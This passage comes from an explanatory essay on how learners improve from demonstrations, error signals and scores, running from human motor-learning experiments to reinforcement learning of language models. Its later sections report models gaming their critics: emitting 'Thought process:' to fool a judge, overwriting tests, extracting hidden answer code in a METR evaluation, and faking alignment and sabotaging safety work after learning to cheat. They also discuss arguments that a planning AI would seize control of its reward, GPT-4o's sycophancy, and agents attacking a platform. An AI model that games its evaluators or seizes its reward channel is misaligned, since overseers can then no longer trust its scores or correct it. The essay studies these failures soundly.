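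The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, receives signals that are closer to corrections. When a person's head turns left, a reflex turns the eyes right to keep the view steady. If the eyes turn too little or too far, the image slips across the retina, and the direction of the slip shows which. Nerve fibres called climbing fibres carry information about this slip to the cerebellum, where it helps to adjust the reflex. A given direction of slip always calls for the same muscles, so the signal is easy to convert into a muscle command. Sutton could fairly reply that the slip isn't an example of desired behaviour, but it carries much more information than a score and doesn't depend on a teacher or a school.

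In his last reply, Patel turned to culture and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. Hunters have to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could work out the whole procedure by reasoning, so each generation has to copy its elders, perhaps with small improvements. Sutton agreed with this account but called imitation "a small thing" on top of trial and error and prediction.

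Sutton and Patel disagree partly about what needs explaining. Sutton thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to human intelligence, while Patel wants to know what lets people build semiconductors and reach the moon. But copying can matter a great deal even if rare. A hunter who had to discover the procedure from results alone would face something like the lock with 20 switches, except that some of the wrong settings are fatal. The hunter learns the order of the steps from the elders' example and the movements through practice.

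### Drawing lines blindfolded

In 1932 Trowbridge and Cason tested how different kinds of feedback affected 60 adults practising drawing lines of a set length. Hanover College's *Motor Learning and Knowledge of Results*, a set of lecture slides, describes the task as drawing a 3-inch line while blindfolded. One group heard only whether each line was right or wrong, while another heard the direction and size of the error in eighths of an inch. Mendes and Godinho (1994), in *Knowledge of Results Precision and Learning*, describe two more groups, one that got no feedback and one that heard nonsense. People who heard the size of their errors did best during practice, which was the only phase the experiment measured.

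Telling a person that their line is "three-eighths too long" almost gives them the correct answer, because it implies that they should make the next one three-eighths shorter. If they hear only "wrong", they don't know whether the next line should be longer or shorter.

*Information vs. Reward as the Active Ingredient of Reinforcement* (1964) describes an experiment on feedback that gives the direction of an error but not its size. Blindfolded people tried to draw lines 7½ inches long. Some heard only "right" or "wrong". Others heard only "long" or "short", so they never heard that a line was right, yet they learned the skill better. As in the number-guessing game, someone who is usually wrong gets more information from the direction of an error than from "right" or "wrong", and also learns how to change the next line.

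More precise feedback helps learners only up to a point. In *Effects of precision of information feedback upon acquisition of a motor skill*, people tried to bowl a ball at 70% of their maximum speed. They did better when they heard a measured time than a rough description, but beyond some level, more precision didn't help. Timing a throw to a hundredth of a second is probably of little use to someone whose throws vary by more than that.

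Mendes and Godinho reviewed 31 experiments on the precision of feedback. In adults, more precise feedback improved performance during practice in 16 of 26 cases. Only 12 of the adult experiments tested people again later, usually without feedback, and precision helped in 5 and made no difference in 7. It didn't help in any of the three experiments that tested adults on a changed task. Counting results this way can miss real effects, because small experiments often fail to detect them. In children, precision helped during practice in 2 of 7 cases. Mendes and Godinho suggest that children may not have enough time to process a number before the next attempt, and that some learners turn the number back into a category such as "a bit long".

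The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that training methods that improve performance during practice may not improve it later. Some methods that make practice harder produce more lasting skills. For example, a person practicing drawing 3-inch lines who hears the exact error after each one can correct the next without learning what 3 inches feels like.

A more recent experiment, *Changing the type of knowledge of results* (2021), tested 48 people on the day after they practised. The group given visual feedback drew better lines than the group given none, but the abstract reports no advantage for precise over vague feedback. The evidence that graded feedback helps people during practice is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves their skill afterwards.

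### Seeing the error or only the score

In *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, Izawa and Shadmehr (2011) compared learning from a visible error with learning from a score. Each person held the handle of a robotic arm and made quick movements towards a target 10 cm away. A screen hid the hand, but some groups saw a cursor that represented it. During training, the cursor's path rotated away from the hand's path by 1 degree every 40 attempts, up to 8 degrees. To keep hitting the target, people had to aim increasingly far to one side.

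One group saw the cursor throughout each movement, and the target exploded when they hit it. Another group never saw the cursor during training, so the explosion was its only feedback, and the hit zone shifted on the same schedule. A third group saw the explosions and also saw the cursor for a fifth of a second at the end of each movement.

| Feedback | Average change in aim | Attempts that hit | Change in where people felt their hand had been |
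|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor throughout, and hit or miss | 7.63° | over 95% | 8.8° |
| Cursor at the end, and hit or miss | about the same | 83% | in between |
| Hit or miss only | 7.49° | 76% | none detected |

People who had only the score learned to adjust their aim just as much as those who saw their errors. This may not contradict the argument that a score teaches less, because the task made learning from a score unusually easy. The target was 6 degrees wide and moved 1 degree at a time, so most attempts kept hitting it. At a success rate of 76%, each hit-or-miss verdict carries about 0.8 bits of information. If the target had moved 8 degrees at once, someone aiming at its old centre would have missed by 5 degrees without knowing which way to move. *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards*, a modelling study, likewise credits the gradual rotation with making it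 possible to demonstrate adaptation from rewards alone. Its model predicts that shaping the reward would also speed up learning.

The score-only group's aim also varied more from one attempt to the next. Izawa and Shadmehr interpret this extra variation as a search for movements that earn more reward, as one would expect from Barto and Dietterich's argument about evaluative feedback. But some of the variation may have arisen because the group couldn't see the cursor.

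The two groups also learned different things. After training, they had to point with the left hand to where the right hand had been. People who had seen the cursor throughout were wrong by about as much as the cursor had been displaced, while those who had learned from hits and misses still knew where their hand had gone. In another experiment, Izawa and Shadmehr tested 27 people on targets up to 30 degrees to either side of the practised one. People who had learned from scores carried the new aim over to these targets less than those who had seen the cursor. In the card and navigation experiments with language models, by contrast, training on scores transferred better than copying examples. How well learning transfers evidently depends on what the learner changes, as well as on whether the feedback is a score.

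The experiments were small, with only seven people in each of the first two groups. The people who saw the cursor also received the score, so Izawa and Shadmehr used a mathematical model to separate the two influences. For people who saw the cursor throughout, the visible error accounted for 7.82 degrees of the change in the model, and reward for only 0.26. When the cursor appeared only at the end, the visible error accounted for 4.53 degrees and reward for 3.33. People seem to rely more on the score when they can't see their errors well.

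Later experiments support the idea that visible errors and scores train different things. In *Explicit learning based on reward prediction error facilitates agile motor adaptations*, people adapted whether they received a sensory error, a signed error at the end of the movement or a right-or-wrong reward. Learning from the sensory error left a pronounced after-effect (people kept correcting when they no longer needed to), while learning from reward left a smaller one.

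A visible error can even make people worse at a task they are doing well. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2018) told people to counter a rotation of the cursor by aiming at a neighbouring target (*Sensory prediction errors, not performance errors, update memories in visuomotor adaptation*). In every version of the experiment, the participants then drifted away from the main target. This makes sense if the brain keeps correcting the difference between the cursor's expected and actual movement, even when the cursor is hitting the target.

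### A mark, the answer or an explanation

In schoolwork, a teacher can give the correct answer. Fabienne van der Kleij, Remco Feskens and Theo Eggen (2015) combined 70 results from 40 studies of computer-based lessons. Feedback that only marked answers right or wrong improved learning by 0.05 standard deviations, giving the correct answer improved it by 0.32, and giving an explanation by 0.49. These gains would put an otherwise average student ahead of about 52%, 63% and 69% of students who hadn't received the feedback.

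Marks probably did so little partly because a student who gets a question wrong often has no chance to try another answer. Being told whether an answer is right helps a learner search for the correct one, but it is of little use if the learner gets only one guess. The three figures are not strictly comparable, however, because they come from different mixes of studies, subjects and students.

A larger analysis by Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie (2020) covered 435 studies, including many outside computer-based lessons. It found an average effect of 0.24 for rewards and punishments, 0.46 for corrective feedback, and 0.99 for feedback rich in information about the task and how to approach it. The results varied greatly between studies, so a given lesson may not achieve an effect of 0.99 even with this richer feedback.

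People also learn from explanations, which don't fit easily into a comparison between scores and targets. Rothschild observes that people don't master mathematics just by generalising from large sets of questions and answers, because teachers also give them rules and principles. For example, a student who understands an explanation of common denominators can work out many sums like 3/4 + 1/8, rather than knowing the answer to just one.

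### Three kinds of learning in three parts of the brain

In 1999 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that different parts of the brain specialise in different kinds of learning:

- The cerebellum specialises in supervised learning, guided by error signals from the climbing fibres.
- The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, specialise in reinforcement learning, guided by reward signals from dopamine neurons.
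- The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, specialises in unsupervised learning, guided by statistical patterns in its inputs.

This was a departure from the older practice of dividing these structures by what they do, such as controlling movement or supporting thought.

Some evidence fits the proposal well. In his 1995 chapter, Barto noted that dopamine neurons behave remarkably like the adaptive critic in an actor-critic system. Izawa and Shadmehr point out that patients with disorders of the basal ganglia have little or no trouble adapting to a rotated cursor. Their explanation is that the patients can see their errors, so the cerebellum can do most of the learning. They also predicted that patients with a damaged cerebellum could adapt if they learned from rewards instead. In 2016 Amanda Therrien and colleagues found that these patients could, although they learned less efficiently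 than healthy people because their movements were noisier.

Other findings complicate this division. In 2017 Mark Wagner and colleagues found cells in the cerebellum of mice that responded to the expectation of a reward. Dimitar Kostadinov and colleagues reported in 2019 that even the climbing fibres, which are thought to supply teaching signals, carry information about rewards. Dopamine neurons also respond to more than reward. Yuji Takahashi and colleagues found in 2017 that these neurons reacted in rats when one flavour of milk unexpectedly replaced another, even though the rats liked both equally well.

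Barto had already warned against matching the parts of a learning system too literally to an animal. An animal probably contains many actor-critic systems, and the "actions" of one may be signals to another part of the brain. In the account he discusses, the cerebellum is part of the environment that the actor in the basal ganglia acts on. Error signals and reward signals can therefore be different kinds of feedback even if several brain regions use both.

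### Praise as a message to a machine

People can also act as critics for machines, for example by pressing one button to praise a robot and another to scold it. The simplest way to use these signals is to treat them as rewards for the robot to maximise, but people may not mean them that way.

Mark Ho and colleagues (2019) tested whether people who teach with reward and punishment use them as reinforcement or as communication, to signal what they want to a learner who will think about why they gave that feedback. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly favoured communication.

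The difference matters if the learner can repeat a rewarded step. Suppose a trainer is teaching a virtual dog to walk home along a garden path. The trainer gives 2 points when the dog steps onto the path, takes away 1 when it steps off, and gives 5 when it gets home, which ends the game. A person would understand this as "stay on the path and go home". A program that maximises points will step on and off the path for as long as it can, gaining 1 point each time. Points based on changes in the dog's expected success, like the step scores for the three-switch lock, would avoid this.

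Trainers also change their standards as the learner improves. James MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) showed people a virtual dog whose behaviour had been improving, staying the same or getting worse. People responded more favourably to the same behaviour when it was an improvement. Good teachers do this, but it means praise doesn't measure the fixed value of an action.

Suppose a dog can do a trick badly, fairly or well, and these are worth 0, 5 and 10 to its trainer. The trainer's praise or scolding equals the value of the attempt minus the dog's current average. When the average is 1, a fair attempt gets +4. Once the dog has nearly mastered the trick and its average is 9.5, a good attempt gets only +0.5. If a program treats praise as a fixed reward and averages it for each action, its average for fair attempts will stay at 4 while its average for good attempts keeps falling. Eventually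 it will go back to doing the trick only fairly well.

MacGlashan and colleagues treat praise as an estimate of an action's advantage, or how much better it is than what the learner currently does on average. Their method, COACH, uses each signal to adjust the current policy rather than storing it as a lasting value of the action. Faint praise for a mastered trick then means the learner has little left to change. Old praise becomes unreliable because the trainer gave it when the learner had different habits.

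If trainers find it hard to give consistent scores, it may be better to ask them for the right action. Adam Bignold and colleagues (2020) had people help a program learn to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Some evaluated the program's last action, while others recommended an action. Those who recommended actions were more accurate, gave more advice per attempt and were willing to help for longer. They also felt that the program followed their advice better. The program could only push the car left, push it right or do nothing, so anyone who understood the task could name the right action about as easily as recognize a wrong one.

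## What happens when the critic or the teacher is wrong

A tired labeller marks 100 out of 10,000 images of the digit 7 as 1. A program that learns from these labels will match their proportions and give the label 1 a probability of about 1% for such images. If it draws its answers from those probabilities, it will make the mistake as often as the labeller did, but if it always gives its most likely answer, it will label these images correctly as 7.

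A critic's mistakes can do more harm. The argument is:

1. A learner that copies a teacher makes the teacher's mistakes about as often as the teacher does.
2. A critic sometimes gives a bad attempt a high score.
3. Training makes high-scoring attempts more common, whether or not they deserved the score.
4. Therefore a critic's rare mistake can come to affect most of what the learner does, while a teacher's rare mistake stays rare.

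Critics sometimes accept bad attempts and reject good ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic critics for language models. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. A simple answer-matching program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones, often because of how they were written.

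The claim about teachers has exceptions. In a task with many steps, one copied mistake can lead to others, as when the car leaves the road. A teacher's rare mistake can also spread if a critic later rewards it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first copied worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated the tests. The models then trained on scores from a critic, a test program that they could overwrite. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of the eight models that skipped the copying also learned to cheat, but their real performance only levelled off. At their peak, the models that cheated did so in 80 to 90% of attempts.

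### A critic that accepts one wrong answer in a hundred

A learner answers a hard question correctly once in 1,000 attempts. The critic accepts every right answer and a random 1% of the wrong ones. In 100,000 attempts, the critic accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. If the learner is right half the time, the same critic accepts 50,000 right answers and 500 wrong ones, so 99% of the accepted answers are right.

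The learner in the first case can still become almost always right if it copies its accepted attempts, as in filtered imitation, even though most of the attempts it copies at first are wrong. A right answer is 100 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 100. The learner will be right 9% of the time in the next round, 91% in the one after that, and then 99.9%.

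The share of accepted attempts that are right therefore matters less than the gap between two acceptance rates:

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

In this example J is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. A baseline removes the reward that right and wrong answers share, so random errors multiply the average update by J. A critic that accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones still pushes the learner in the right direction, with a fifth of the strength of a perfect critic. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised version of GRPO and show that accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and falls towards zero if J is negative. But their analysis follows average updates, and a learner with few attempts may not produce enough right answers for the errors to average out.

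In most experiments, learners tolerate random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and sometimes reversed all the marks for a group of attempts. Reversing the marks reverses the update, so if this happens 20% of the time, the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the normal one. The model finished within 1 point of the 89% it scored with accurate marks, although given the margin of error, the loss could have been as large as 2.9 points. Reversing 10% of the marks individually rather than by group lowered the score by about 2 points.

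These results depend on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, one Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the marks reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training with no errors, while a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the marks were reversed. Qwen results also need careful interpretation, because in another study a Qwen model trained on completely random rewards improved by 21.4 points, and researchers still disagree about why.

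A critic's error rate may also change as the learner improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, probably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing. If the strong model were right half the time and the judge accepted all its right answers, only about 55% of the accepted answers would be right.

### One wrong answer that always passes

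Now suppose that the critic always accepts one particular wrong answer, and that the learner initially gives it 1% of the time. The critic still accepts 1% of the other wrong answers at random. If the learner copies its accepted attempts, its answers change as follows:

| | Right | Wrong, but always accepted | Other wrong answers | Share of attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 2.1% |
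| After one round | 4.8% | 47.9% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| After two rounds | 9.0% | 90.1% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

The critic's marks for the learner have risen from very low to nearly perfect. The learner's true success rate has also improved, but it will never pass 9.1%. The critic gives the right answer and the favoured wrong one the same mark, so the learner still gives the right one about once for every ten times it gives the wrong one.

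The learner can exploit the critic's flaw without knowing about it. If it occasionally gives the wrong answer the critic favours, training makes that answer more common. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO can make the result more extreme. When several answers earn the same reward, the one that was most likely at the start eventually crowds out the others, and here that would be the wrong answer.

A flaw in the critic is also easier to learn to exploit if the same response works on every question. Each time the critic passes a blank page, the learner becomes more likely to hand one in on every other question. Right answers differ from question to question, so rewarding one does less to teach the others.

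*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that accidentally rewarded empty answers. The critic was a language model with 72 billion parameters. The learner stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the critic consistently accepted. The critic could accept even a single colon. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the learner's outputs ended up as "Thought Process:".

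Finding a flaw also takes luck. In another experiment in the survey, 5 of 10 training runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A flaw or a right answer that the learner would hit only once in a billion attempts will probably not affect its training. More generally, a learner that chooses its own attempts influences its training data.

### Why a smaller error can do more damage

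In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of error by building flaws into an otherwise perfect critic. The critic marked two language models' answers to addition and subtraction problems with decimal numbers. The models began with about 20% of answers right and could reach about 90% with accurate marks. Random errors at moderate rates only delayed their improvement.

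In one test, the critic accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and at 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with accurate marks. The harm depended on the behaviour that came with the word. With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of its usual working. Every attempt then passed, so the marks could not improve its arithmetic further. With "python", the model wrote a program that it couldn't run and made up the output.

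In another test, the critic accepted near misses. Within about 50 steps it was accepting almost every attempt, and learning stalled. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the flaw so that the critic accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, performance got worse. The narrower critic accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, so a designer comparing initial error rates would have chosen it, but it seems to have taught the models to aim consistently too high or too low.

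Wrongly rejecting answers did less damage, even when it was extreme. When one critic rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other model inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the program used to detect the language. But if a critic rejects every answer in some subject, the learner can't work around it and learns nothing about that subject.

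In the experiments, training also did not always make high-scoring attempts more common. If a favoured phrase was rare at the start and usually came with bad work, it became rarer still. Rewards for right answers pushed the model away from the phrase before it had used the phrase often enough to benefit.

### Weak tests and wrong answer keys

Real critics often have flaws that don't give the learner a trick that works across problems. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming problems, each with about three tests. Three tests miss many mistakes, and a wrong program that passes them once will pass every time. Zhang trained a comparison group with about a hundred extra tests per problem.

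The weak tests inflated the training scores by 8.37 points, but on new problems the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower. Zhang's statistical upper limit for that gap was 0.75 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 400 training steps. About half of these programs had real bugs. For the rest, the two sets of tests gave different results for other reasons.

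Zhang found that the untrained models had already been making the same mistakes. The mistakes looked accidental, and a bug that passes on one problem usually doesn't help on the next, so training had little to reinforce even though the critic was consistently wrong. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang leaves open whether the mistakes would become more common with larger models or longer training.

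A wrong answer key is more harmful because it also marks the right answer as wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the correct answers to a set of mathematics problems with wrong ones that the same model had given earlier. Training on this key left accuracy 8 to 10% lower than training on the correct one, and worked no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. The model earned more reward from the wrong key than from the right one because the wrong answers matched mistakes it already tended to make.

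Zhu and Kang checked the data behind one of several earlier claims that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. They found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. They also examined 600 database questions with human-written answers and had to correct 62% of them. Models trained on the original answers were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

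The tolerance for errors that Plesner and colleagues report is consistent with this, because they drew new random errors each time a problem came up. They state that they did not model a critic's lasting blind spots. An error in an answer key is the same every time, so more training doesn't average it out.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

When people's judgements provide the feedback, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its predictions as scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured what happens when a learner pushes these scores as high as it can. Collecting enough judgements from people would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its preferences as the truth. They trained smaller reward models,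 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it from up to 90,000 comparisons, and then optimised a language model against these imitations.

The imitation's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. One way to optimise was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score, with n as large as 60,000. The gain in true score then followed

R = d(α − βd),

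where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave a higher peak.

Random errors alone would not explain the fall if both the errors and the true quality followed a bell curve. Suppose the predicted score is the true quality plus an independent error that varies as much as the quality does. An answer that scores 4 points above average will then be only 2 points better on average, because error accounts for half of the difference. An answer that scores 8 points above average will be 4 points better. Quality rises less than the score does, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Since the true score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or something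 else was wrong, such as the reward model misjudging unusual answers.

Earlier work found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Because each comparison covers two answers, a designer with M comparisons learns about at most 2M answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random answers is at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. A thousand comparisons can therefore yield a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million a gain of at most 5.4, even if all of them are relevant to the question. Moving further from the original model doesn't raise this limit.

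Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. Both studies used a model in place of people, who judge less consistently and may have blind spots of their own.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

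OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This is an early assessment of several changes made at once, not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

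The tests before the release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but a flattering model would do well in a trial that relies on users' approval, so the trial had the same weakness as the reward it was meant to check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. The users' ratings probably reflected what users liked in the moment, but OpenAI mistakenly treated them as a measure of a good answer.

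### Cheating in a test, and what cheating can teach

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A model can do something similar in a test, where no training takes place. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

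METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A training program that counted the cheating attempts as successes would have rewarded them.

Rewarding a model for cheating can change its behaviour on other tasks. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which a model learned about ways to cheat and then trained on real programming tasks where those cheats were possible. As the researchers expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious requests, pretend to share its developers' aims, and sabotage code, although nothing in the training had rewarded sabotage. When asked to help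 with safety research, it attempted sabotage in 12% of trials. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

The researchers had deliberately given the model knowledge of the tricks, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen by itself. Zhang notes that the wrong programs in the weak-test experiment did not involve cheating, which seems to matter here. A model that passes a weak test despite an unintentional bug may not have learned anything about deception.

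### Does a rewarded system come to want reward?

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a system trained on scores doesn't necessarily want a high score, though people often describe it that way. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the habits this produces need not be about reward.

Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. If it has never tampered with the computer that records its rewards, training can't have strengthened tampering. The robot may end up with a strong tendency to bin rubbish and no tendency to tamper with the computer. The update rules support this description. REINFORCE, for example, makes rewarded actions more likely, but no step in it gives the learner the aim of being rewarded.

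In the same year Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that we should expect something different from advanced systems that plan. The robot's reward could come from a clean floor or from the number in the computer, and its experience fits both explanations equally well. They predict different rewards only if someone changes the number. A robot that chooses actions by predicting their reward would have good reason to test the second explanation and, if the test confirmed it, to keep control of the number.

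The two arguments concern different kinds of system. A program that plans with a learned model of its reward has something like the goal that Cohen and colleagues describe, but a policy that training has only pushed towards some actions and away from others need not have it. However, a policy of pursuing reward would score well on almost every task. Once a learner can work out how its critic operates, it may try this policy, and training would then strengthen it like any other policy that scores well.

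Several results fit Turner's account. Egashira and colleagues found that models moved away from favoured phrases that were rare at the start and usually came with bad work, even though using them would have earned more reward. Zhang's models repeated mistakes they had already been making. The sabotage in Anthropic's study had earned no reward, so a desire for reward doesn't explain it well. These cases also show that a system can be dangerous without wanting reward.

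METR's test is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to pass that were specific to unfamiliar tasks, and METR observed it reasoning about how the evaluation worked. A fixed habit, such as writing "Thought process:", couldn't explain this. A general habit of finding out what the checker accepts could, but it would be hard in practice to distinguish from a goal of passing. A clearer test would offer a model a new way to raise its score that conflicts with everything training has rewarded. A model that used it would be pursuing the score, whereas one with ordinary habits would probably ignore it.

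### What a copier inherits

A learner that only copies its teacher takes on the teacher's faults, although it has no score to exploit. Text written by people contains prejudice, outdated claims and popular myths, and training a model to predict the next token pushes it to reproduce them. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested language models on questions that people often answer with a common misconception. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Later training has changed how models behave, but the result shows that a model can repeat more human errors as it gets better at predicting human text.

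Copying also keeps the learner close to its teacher's level of skill, though not always below it. If five teachers each answer 70% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, a learner that gives the majority answer will be right 84% of the time. Following the majority removes only the mistakes that differ between teachers. If all five believe the same myth, the learner will repeat it, and none of them can demonstrate a method that nobody has discovered.

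The remaining risk arises when the teacher knows something the learner doesn't. Suppose an expert writes that a certain bridge opened in 1932. The learner has never seen the date, and to it any of 20 years is equally likely. It can copy the expert's habit of naming a year without hesitation, but not the knowledge behind it. On similar questions it will then sound as sure as the expert but be right one time in twenty. The programmer's driving copy had the same problem when the teacher relied on a mirror that the camera didn't show.

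A critic can discourage such guesses only if it scores a wrong answer below "I don't know". Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 on average, so the learner does better to say "I don't know". If a wrong answer also scores 0, as in most of the experiments with right-or-wrong marks, the guess averages 0.05, and training will favour the confident guess that copying would have produced.

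## Choosing training signals for systems that outperform their teachers

People can often rate attempts at tasks they can't do themselves, as Barto and Dietterich observed with master-level chess. If people could rate attempts reliably for every task, anyone could train a system to outperform its teachers by scoring enough attempts.

### When judging is easier than doing

The clearest cases of answers that are easier to check than to find come from mathematics. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The gap widens with longer numbers. A phone can check the factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number in an instant, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a lifetime.

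Computers can also check formal proofs. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every line follows from the axioms and the earlier lines. This checking requires no insight into the proof, so the program can score proofs that none of its users could have written. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from such checks. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved.

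People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended, because the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If someone writes "for some number" where the problem requires "for every number", the checker will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Experts translated the Olympiad problems by hand for this reason.

A plausible report on an unfamiliar subject is much harder to judge. Suppose a report on dam safety makes 200 factual claims, five of which are false, and a reader who isn't an engineer has time to check ten. If she picks the ten at random, she will miss all five errors 77% of the time, and even more often if the false claims are the hardest to check. But she will notice immediately whether the report is clear, confident and consistent with what she already believes, so her scores will mostly depend on those qualities.

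In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training models on human feedback made them better at convincing people their answers were right, but no better at answering questions about a text or solving programming problems. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. After training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and by 18.3% on the programming problems. Judges with more time would presumably have caught more mistakes, but few people will spend an hour on every answer they rate.

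Judging is easier than doing when a good attempt comes with evidence that the judge can check quickly. A judge can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, but has no quick way to check a forecast of how a pension reform will affect people in 2060. The forecast has no correct answer to copy and no reliable score, and no training method can create one. A designer who trains on experts' impressions will get a system that is good at impressing experts. She can instead train on forecasts that come true or fail within months and hope that the skill carries over, or divide the question into parts that somebody can check. If neither works, she can leave the question to people.

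### Why language models predict, then copy, then learn from scores

Developers usually train a language model in three stages:

1. The model predicts the next token of a huge amount of text. This is cheap and gives the model most of its knowledge, but the model learns to continue text rather than to help a user.
2. The model copies demonstrations of good answers, each of which costs a person's time or a stronger model's computation.
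3. The model produces its own answers and learns from scores, which come from people's preferences, a reward model or an automatic check. The scores can reward an answer better than any the teacher would have written.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made this order well known in 2022 with InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons between answers and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. People preferred answers from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

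The order makes sense because each stage makes the next one more efficient. Suppose a pretrained model gives a usable answer once in 1,000 attempts, and demonstrations raise this to 30%. If the model makes 16 attempts at each question, the share of questions with at least one usable answer rises from 1.6% to 99.7%. A critic can then compare good and bad attempts at nearly every question, whereas before the demonstrations it would have had almost nothing to reward.

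Developers sometimes repeat the stages. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on a few thousand demonstrations and then on scores. It then collected about 600,000 successful reasoning attempts, added 200,000 other examples, and fine-tuned on all of them before another round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without the demonstrations, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. So demonstrations are not strictly necessary if pretraining already makes success common enough.

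Two documents from OpenAI fit the last part of this account. The 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer. In September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Both documents treat reinforcement learning as a distinct stage with its own dangers, but because they come from a single company, they are weak evidence about the whole industry.

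One danger is that a model may do harm while it explores. OpenAI restructured its research systems after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access because they cannot yet rely on alignment to prevent harm.

### Helping the critic with assistants and debates

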